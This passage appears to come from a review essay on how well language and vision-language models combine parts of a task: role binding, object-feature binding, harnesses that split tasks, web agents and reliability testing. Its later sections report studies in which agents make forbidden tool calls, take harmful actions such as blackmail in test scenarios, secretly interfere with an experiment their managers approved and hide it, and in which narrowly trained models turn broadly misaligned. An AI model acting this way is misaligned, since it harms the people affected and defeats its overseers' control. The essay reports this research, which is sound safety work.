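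GPT-4o often shifted towards the plausible reading when it had to do arithmetic. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini shifted slightly the same way but stayed close to 100 per cent accurate. A small group of people did worse, with accuracy on implausible sentences of 92 per cent without arithmetic and 75 per cent with it, compared with 95 and 82 per cent on plausible ones. These figures leave out sentence types that a model or the group of people often misread even without arithmetic, so they understate how difficult such sentences can be. Still, by 2025 simple role reversals in text were no longer a serious obstacle for reasoning models. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) similarly found that the strongest models did as well on confusing sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", as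 on easier counterparts.

Matching a sentence to a picture is a harder test, because the roles in both have to agree. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) uses 192 pictures in which a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse. Each picture comes with sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla. Some sentences begin with the person being acted on, as in "Blue is pushed by red", so a model that treats the first person mentioned as the one acting will get them wrong.

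Abtahi and Maksud asked eight open-weight models three separate questions: who is acting in the picture, who is acting according to the sentence, and whether the sentence describes the picture correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on each. The table shows some of the worst results, all for sentences that mention the person acted on before the person acting.

| Model and language | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both together |
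|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Turkish | 99.0 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, German | 99.4 | 36.4 | 18.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B misread the German sentences even without a picture. The two smaller models identified the person acting in the picture and in the sentence but could not reliably compare the two. When Abtahi and Maksud used an ordinary program to compare a model's separate answers, InternVL's accuracy on the Japanese sentences rose by 44.9 percentage points. Telling the models to identify both people before answering often made the results worse.

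Part of this gap may be due to a bias towards answering yes. InternVL accepted 99.4 per cent of the matching Japanese sentences, but also 90.3 per cent of the mismatched ones. Raising the threshold for a yes increased its accuracy to 87.8 per cent, although setting the threshold required examples with known answers. The model's internal state therefore seems to have contained much of the information about whether the roles matched, even when its answer was wrong.

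Some models largely avoided these failures. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90 per cent on every set of sentences that put the person acted on first, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally scored high. Still, the test shows that models, at least small ones, can succeed on a picture and a sentence separately but fail on the two together.

### Which object is red

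The binding problem also affects human vision. People who glimpse a red circle and a blue square sometimes report a blue circle and a red square, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that models process all parts of an image in parallel, without picking out one location at a time, and may make the same kind of mistake.

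*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models mistake one object's property for another's, using 9,580 questions about 524 photographs. Each photograph shows three to six objects of one kind, such as a row of cars, and one question might ask for the colour of the leftmost car. Answering with the colour of a different car in the row counts as a misbinding. An answer that fits none of the cars falls into a separate category.

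Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 80.1 per cent of the questions correctly, and 5.8 per cent of its answers were misbindings. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.5 per cent correctly, and 9.3 per cent of its answers were misbindings. Five older open models with seven or eight billion weights misbound 14 to 34 per cent of the time. In all seven models, 77 to 85 per cent of misbindings came from a neighbouring object. Some of this is expected by chance, because in a row of three both other objects are next to the middle one. All seven models are now behind the best, so the results are weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would make this mistake.

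Shared representations may contribute to these errors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for objects of different colours and shapes. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar states, roughly as expected if the model combined separate codes for colour and shape. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

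Reusable codes therefore help a network with new combinations but also make objects in the same picture easier to confuse, much as overlapping role vectors cause intrusions in Smolensky's scheme. An atomic code would avoid this confusion but would not generalise to new combinations.

People get round this problem by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to write the coordinates of each object in turn before giving a count. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention settled on the matching object. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model skipped the objects in between, so it was using these patterns to go from one object to the next. Training three other small models to point to objects in this way eliminated binding errors in the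 tasks studied and improved performance on inputs unlike the training data.

### Unrelated tasks in one prompt

Combining tasks can cause errors even when the tasks are unrelated. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them into one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, and the accuracy of small open models fell further.

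The main reason seems to be that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. With *k* questions, each received roughly *k*ᵐ times as much reasoning as it did alone, with a median *m* of −0.54. At that median, each of ten questions would receive about 29 per cent of the reasoning it received alone. Models can still answer easy questions with that much less reasoning, but they often fail those that need long reasoning. Responses rarely came near the models' length limits, so lack of space does not explain the effect.

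The questions do not depend on one another, so this is not a failure of role binding. However, it affects how to interpret other tests of composition, because a model that fails a ten-part task may be able to combine the parts but not be spending enough effort on each. The loss is modest for stronger models. When Li and colleagues put six questions in each prompt without first selecting those that the model could reliably answer, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.7 per cent.

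### Letting a program do the combining

Abtahi and Maksud's fix for the role-matching task was to have the model answer two familiar questions and have a program do the comparison. A harness can use the same approach on much larger tasks.

Many agent harnesses add every action and result to one growing prompt, from which the model chooses its next step. After hours of work, that prompt may look unlike anything in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied an alternative, the Recursive Language Model (RLM). Suppose an agent has to count how many of 5,000 customers' questions are about places. An RLM could proceed as follows.

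1. The harness stores all the questions in a variable, outside the model's prompt. The main model sees the instruction and only those parts of the data that it asks to see.
2. The main model writes code that divides the questions into batches of 50.
3. The code sends each batch to a separate model call, which labels every question in it.
4. The code collects the labels and counts them.

With 50,000 questions, the code would make 1,000 calls instead of 100, but each call would still receive 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as *locally in-distribution* because each one receives a familiar kind of input, even though the whole task is new. They use the term loosely, for any prompt a model can reasonably handle, whether or not its training included that prompt. This definition risks being circular, because a call would count as in-distribution simply by succeeding. Zhang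 and colleagues therefore also measured the accuracy of individual calls on a task with known labels, and found it similarly high on the training tasks and the longer test tasks.

To test whether this division of labour carries over to longer tasks, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model from 2025, with several harnesses and without one. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and trained only on short tasks. The test tasks were 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while test texts had up to four million tokens and eight items.

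The model without a harness often did better than the others on the short training tasks but struggled on the long ones. With the RLM, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not make further model calls also did well when code alone could solve the problem, but it struggled when the agent had to read and judge many separate items, as in the customer-questions example.

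The RLM also transferred strategies between subjects better than the alternatives did. For example, it did better on a task about spam after training to classify questions by type, and better at finding similar mathematics problems after training to find documents with similar writing styles. The tasks in each pair are worded very differently, but the same way of dividing them into pieces works for both.

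Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on easier, artificial tasks with simulated tools and model calls. After this training, the model's results within the RLM improved by an average of 26.9 per cent on eight difficult benchmarks, and it used about half as many tokens. All the training experiments used small or medium-sized models, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain.

These successes are evidence about the whole system more than about the network inside it. Variables and loops form a conventional symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They are systematic by default, because a variable can hold any list and a loop treats every batch the same way. The network still has to write suitable code and handle each piece, but it no longer has to represent the whole structure at once.

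### Web pages with more parts

Agents that operate websites face a similar difficulty when a page contains many components, such as menus, forms and search boxes. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on artificial pages built by combining ten basic types of component. Each page had three to eight components, with 100 tasks for each number. The tests covered only two models, the small Qwen3-8B and the old GPT-4o-mini.

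| Model | Three components | Eight components | Eight, after dividing the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 88% |

The greater number of chances to make a mistake explains only part of the decline as components are added. If every component were equally hard and errors were independent, the scores on three components would imply scores on eight of about 65 per cent for Qwen3-8B (0.85^(8/3)) and 92 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The actual scores were far lower. After the agents divided the page, their scores came close to these predictions, which suggests that most of the extra difficulty came from having all the components present at once.

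There were other changes besides dividing the page. For each part, the agent chose a smaller goal, picked out the relevant section and proposed an action. It then tested the action in an isolated copy of that section and used successful actions as examples when it attempted the full page. The testing and the examples probably helped too.

Qwen3-8B performed much worse on realistic websites, completing 12.1 per cent of tasks on part of the WebArena benchmark. Further training with divided pages raised this to 21.0 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for training on the full pages with correct answers available. Most attempts still failed, but the result for such a small model is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

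### How a divided task can still fail

Dividing a task works only if each piece contains everything needed to solve it. In the NoRA story about Mary, John and Eve, a harness that gave one call only the facts linking Mary to Rome would leave out the sentence about Eve, and even a very capable model could not work out the answer without it.

A model can also learn to divide tasks in a way that works in training but fails on larger tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested another harness, Pi, which resembles common coding agents. The model using it learned to have assistants read fixed portions of the data, or to write out long lists by hand. These methods worked on short inputs but not on long ones.

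A model that writes a program does not always find a general rule either. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models 16 strings of four letters, each paired with a four-by-four grid, and asked for a program that would turn any of the strings into its grid. Each letter determined four cells. When those four cells formed a row, OpenAI's o3-mini usually found the rule, and its programs scored 95.7 out of 100 for how well they used it. When the four cells were scattered, the programs still reproduced nearly every grid but scored only 0.67, because they mostly treated each string as a separate case, much like a lookup table. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

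Even when a task is divided well, individual calls can go wrong. If each of 100 calls has a 99 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37 per cent. An error matters much more when each step depends on the last than when the result is a count, which one wrong label changes by only one. In *TheoPhysEval*, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread to the later ones.

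Models can also make errors in the final step, putting the pieces together, if they do it without a program. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, nearly all from the smallest models, in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then wrote down a different answer.

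## What test results justify expecting in new situations

It takes several steps of reasoning to get from a network's failure on withheld combinations to the conclusion that nobody can trust it in new situations.

1. The network gets withheld combinations wrong.
2. So it has no general rule for combining those parts.
3. So it will fail on other new combinations too, including in other tasks.
4. Its users will give it such combinations.
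5. So its errors will be too frequent, too harmful or too hard to notice for anyone to rely on it.

Each step can fail. The zero scores on COGS came partly from the notation, and the ESBN could choose the right image even when it could not draw it, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the rule. Vegner and colleagues add that such errors become harder to interpret as systems gain components. The third step is also weak. T5 and LLaMA had nearly the same average on SLOG but failed on different questions, so failure on one structure is a poor guide to performance on another. The last two steps depend on how people use the model, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

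The opposite inference, that a system can be trusted because it passed a test, has similar gaps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. Changing the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate the old evidence.

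### Average, worst case and predictability

Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. Agent A always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while agent B has a 10 per cent chance of failing any task. A's worst-case performance is much worse, because it never completes some tasks. But A is also more predictable, and anyone who knows which tasks it fails can give those to someone else.

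In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of predictability by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the proportion of successful attempts at a task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.8² = 0.64. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on easy questions look more like A's, since they mostly recur on the same questions, but this helps users only if they can recognise such questions in advance.

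Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the study's combined measure of reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most models handled simulated tool faults well, but many were still sensitive to how an instruction was worded. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

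A model could also help by reporting when it is likely to be wrong. If it assigns 90 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Models had also generally become better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

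### 125,000 sentences and 150 pairs

A test of whether a model understands sentences like "the otter chased the cat" might use 50 animals and 50 actions, with each animal able to act or be acted on. That gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 sentences, including those in which an animal acts on itself, but only 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 filler-role pairs, such as otter-as-actor.

The number of tests needed depends on what causes the model's errors.

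| Errors depend on | Cases to cover | Fewest sentences that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| One filler in one role | 150 | 50 |
| Two fillers together, such as the action and the object | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| The whole sentence | 125,000 | 125,000 |

The first row needs only 50 sentences because each one tests three pairs at once. If the model is systematic, its errors should mostly belong in that row, and testing it takes 1/2,500 as many sentences as checking every one. But those 50 tests cannot establish that the model is systematic. Lake and Baroni's network would have passed many tests of single words, although its accuracy on some queries depended on which colour filled which position.

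Random testing avoids this assumption. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 sentences at random and the model gets them all right. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, or 375 of the 125,000 sentences. This bound applies only to sentences drawn in the same way.

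Now suppose that the training and test sentences come from the same collection of text, in which the otter is never the object. The model could get all 2,500 possible sentences with the otter as object wrong, 2 per cent of the total, and still pass a million tests drawn from that collection. If the tester instead drew 1,000 sentences at random from all 125,000, about 20 would have the otter as object, and the chance of drawing none would be less than one in 500 million. A tester who suspected the gap could find it by testing a single sentence with the otter as object.

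Real language has no such list of 150 pairs, so testers have to guess where the gaps are. An ordinary test may not reveal them. Role-token bias in the training data led Li and Webb's small networks to learn a shortcut, but their accuracy on such a test stayed near its ceiling.

### When errors compound and when parts do not combine

Small errors compound over a long task, as in the example of 100 model calls. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Making each step more reliable reduces this problem. For example, a check that caught and repaired half of the errors would raise the chance to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

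A failure of composition occurs when each part is right but the whole is wrong, so making the parts more accurate does not help. For example, Willkomm and colleagues' network could do both halves of a rule chain but almost never the whole chain. Pan and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Every component appears to have done its job, but nothing in the system checked whether the procedure was still in force.

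If a model's score on a whole task is far below the product of its scores on the steps, this suggests that it fails to combine the steps, as the agents' unexpectedly low scores on crowded web pages did. But multiplying the scores assumes that errors are independent, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Shared failures matter most for checking work. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent, but two copies of a model that miss the same errors will still miss 10 per cent.

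### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a good score on single steps can hide failures on whole tasks. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn, given the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route between places it had not seen paired before.

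The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

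A detour takes the taxi to places where a shortest route would never go, so the network trained on shortest routes had little practice at continuing from there. Random walks pass through many such places. The variety of routes may not explain the whole difference, because the random-walk network was also larger and trained on 91 million routes instead of 2.9 million.

Legal next moves are weak evidence of understanding because they can be easy to find by chance. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

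Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and the result contained impossible streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips. They concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the true map.

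Later research qualifies that conclusion. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk network's internal states. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's state at least 90 per cent of the time. When they edited the state to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

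The network's main problem was losing track of the taxi's location. The vectors for different intersections overlap, so they can interfere with one another, as overlapping roles can in Smolensky's scheme. The signal for the current intersection became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves but was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary routes but 5.4 per cent in one of the tests. Strengthening the signal raised the success rate on routes with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which cut failures by about a quarter.

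The original diagnosis fits the network trained on shortest routes better, because only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the same 90 per cent standard in its internal states.

The passenger gets a bad route either way, but the cause affects where to expect the next failure. A network with streets missing from its map should fail in particular parts of the city, while one that loses track of its position should fail on long journeys anywhere in the city.

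### Reasons to expect better

Much of the evidence for failure comes from small networks with narrow training data, and it may not apply to the best current models. A broadly trained model will receive few inputs that are new in every respect, and GPT-6 Astra's physics results are strong evidence that such a model can adapt familiar methods to new cases.

This is a good argument for expecting high average performance but a weaker one for expecting good performance in the worst case, because broad training makes gaps rarer without revealing where they are. Long tasks can also put a model in unfamiliar situations even if each part is familiar, as the taxi routes did.

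Another argument is that people fail too, even on easy questions, and nobody concludes that they are useless in new situations. A model should often be compared with the person who would otherwise do the work. But people tend to have different gaps in their abilities, while every copy of a model has the same ones, so a single gap can cause the same error in thousands of places at once.

An agent can also have its work checked, by running the program it has written or asking a person to approve an action. Such checks can make an unreliable model useful if they catch errors that the model misses. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Whether a failed test is a reason for distrust therefore depends partly on who or what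 will catch the errors.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of this training has taken place in chat. An agent can also use tools, for example to open records or send payments. If a model refuses a harmful request in chat, will it also refuse to carry out that request when it has the tools to do so?

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026 on harmful requests in settings such as finance and education. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 per cent of cases, and the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. With instructions that stressed safety, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 95 per cent of cases and the others in 38 to 73 per cent. Even then, models refused the request in their final message after attempting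 a forbidden action in 219 cases. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports refusals alongside prohibited tool calls.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) matched each harmful chat request with a version for a model with tools. They then looked only at the requests a model had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe action with tools |
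|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

A model can have a low figure in the last column because it rarely uses tools, even if it does not recognise harmful actions. Command R used a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no tools in 74 per cent of cases with neutral instructions, and when they counted only cases in which a model used at least one tool, the six models avoided forbidden calls just 11 to 24 per cent of the time. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the requests were designed to be harmful and many were also designed to get round safety training. The models in the table are also older open models.

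The results are good evidence that a refusal in chat does not guarantee safe action. They are less clear evidence that models fail to generalise systematically, because Gupta and colleagues had to reword the requests to mention the tools. Safe action may also require something that refusal training did not teach. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is all or nothing, while an agent often needs to do a task within limits. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder should use a tool that can reach only that folder, not the whole account. A model could choose the wrong tool here even if its habit of refusing transferred perfectly.

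But safety training can carry over to new situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, in tests using fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had been almost entirely chat without tools. They compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which had taken the harmful action in 22 per cent of test runs.

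Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data. Training on chats in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, without using tools, achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on these chats also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on situations like those in the test.

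So what a model learns from the chat data seems to matter more than whether the data resemble the test. The models and tests are Anthropic's own, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also warn that training on situations close to a test can improve the score without making the model much safer in general, which makes the test less useful for finding problems.

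New tests still find failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated situations in which current agents would behave badly. In one, an agent's managers had overruled its objection to an AI experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored zero for misbehaviour on the earlier tests, interfered in 8 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

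Lynch and colleagues chose and adjusted the situations to produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in use. The number of runs is also small. Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly, but no cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent in that situation, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 sentences.

### When the wrong rule generalises

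Systematic generalisation makes a model more reliable only if the model has learned the right rule. Suppose a model that knows 50 animals learns that the first animal mentioned is always the one acting. It will apply this rule to all 50, including those it has never seen in that role, and misread every sentence like "the cat was chased by the otter". A model that applied the rule less consistently would get some of these sentences right. The consistent error causes more misreadings, but it is also easier to find, because almost any passive sentence will reveal it.

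Something similar can happen with a model's general conduct, although this does not involve roles and fillers. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. According to a press summary in Japanese, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the trained version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

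*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers an explanation. A model can learn to behave badly only in the narrow task, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for the network. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict that the bad behaviour would become general, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's intuitions on how far a model will generalise what it learns.

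Stopping training early can prevent the spread. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models and found that the spread appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they trained models on medical data instead, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases.

### What each kind of evidence adds

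Matched role swaps are the easiest way to find a suspected gap. For example, a test that changes only who chases whom rules out explanations based on word choice. Swaps cannot find gaps that nobody thinks to test. They are also limited evidence of how a model gets its answers, so Cao and Wang give correct outputs at most 4 per cent of the weight when deciding whether a network uses a representation of roles.

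When researchers control a model's training, they know what it has and has not seen, which they usually do not know when they test a finished model. Controlled training therefore gives the best evidence about causes, but applying that evidence to a much larger model requires assuming that the same causes operate there.

Testing is practical only if success in a few cases can be treated as evidence about others. Internal analysis can give this assumption some support, for example by showing that a network uses the same object role for 49 animals and that edits to that role have the same effect for all of them. It can also explain failures, as it did for the taxi routes, which helps predict where others will occur. But it does not guarantee that the network will form the right code for the fiftieth animal, or that later layers will use that code correctly.

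Monitoring a system in use can find problems nobody anticipated, because it draws on the situations people actually bring to the system. Pan and colleagues stress that an operator also has to record how often people use the system in order to turn incidents into an error rate. Monitoring can also limit harm if it can block actions. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments with neutral instructions, automatic rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, although the models attempted forbidden actions about as often as before. But monitoring finds most errors only after they have happened, and it counts only those that someone recognises, so a fluent answer that names the wrong animal could easily be missed.
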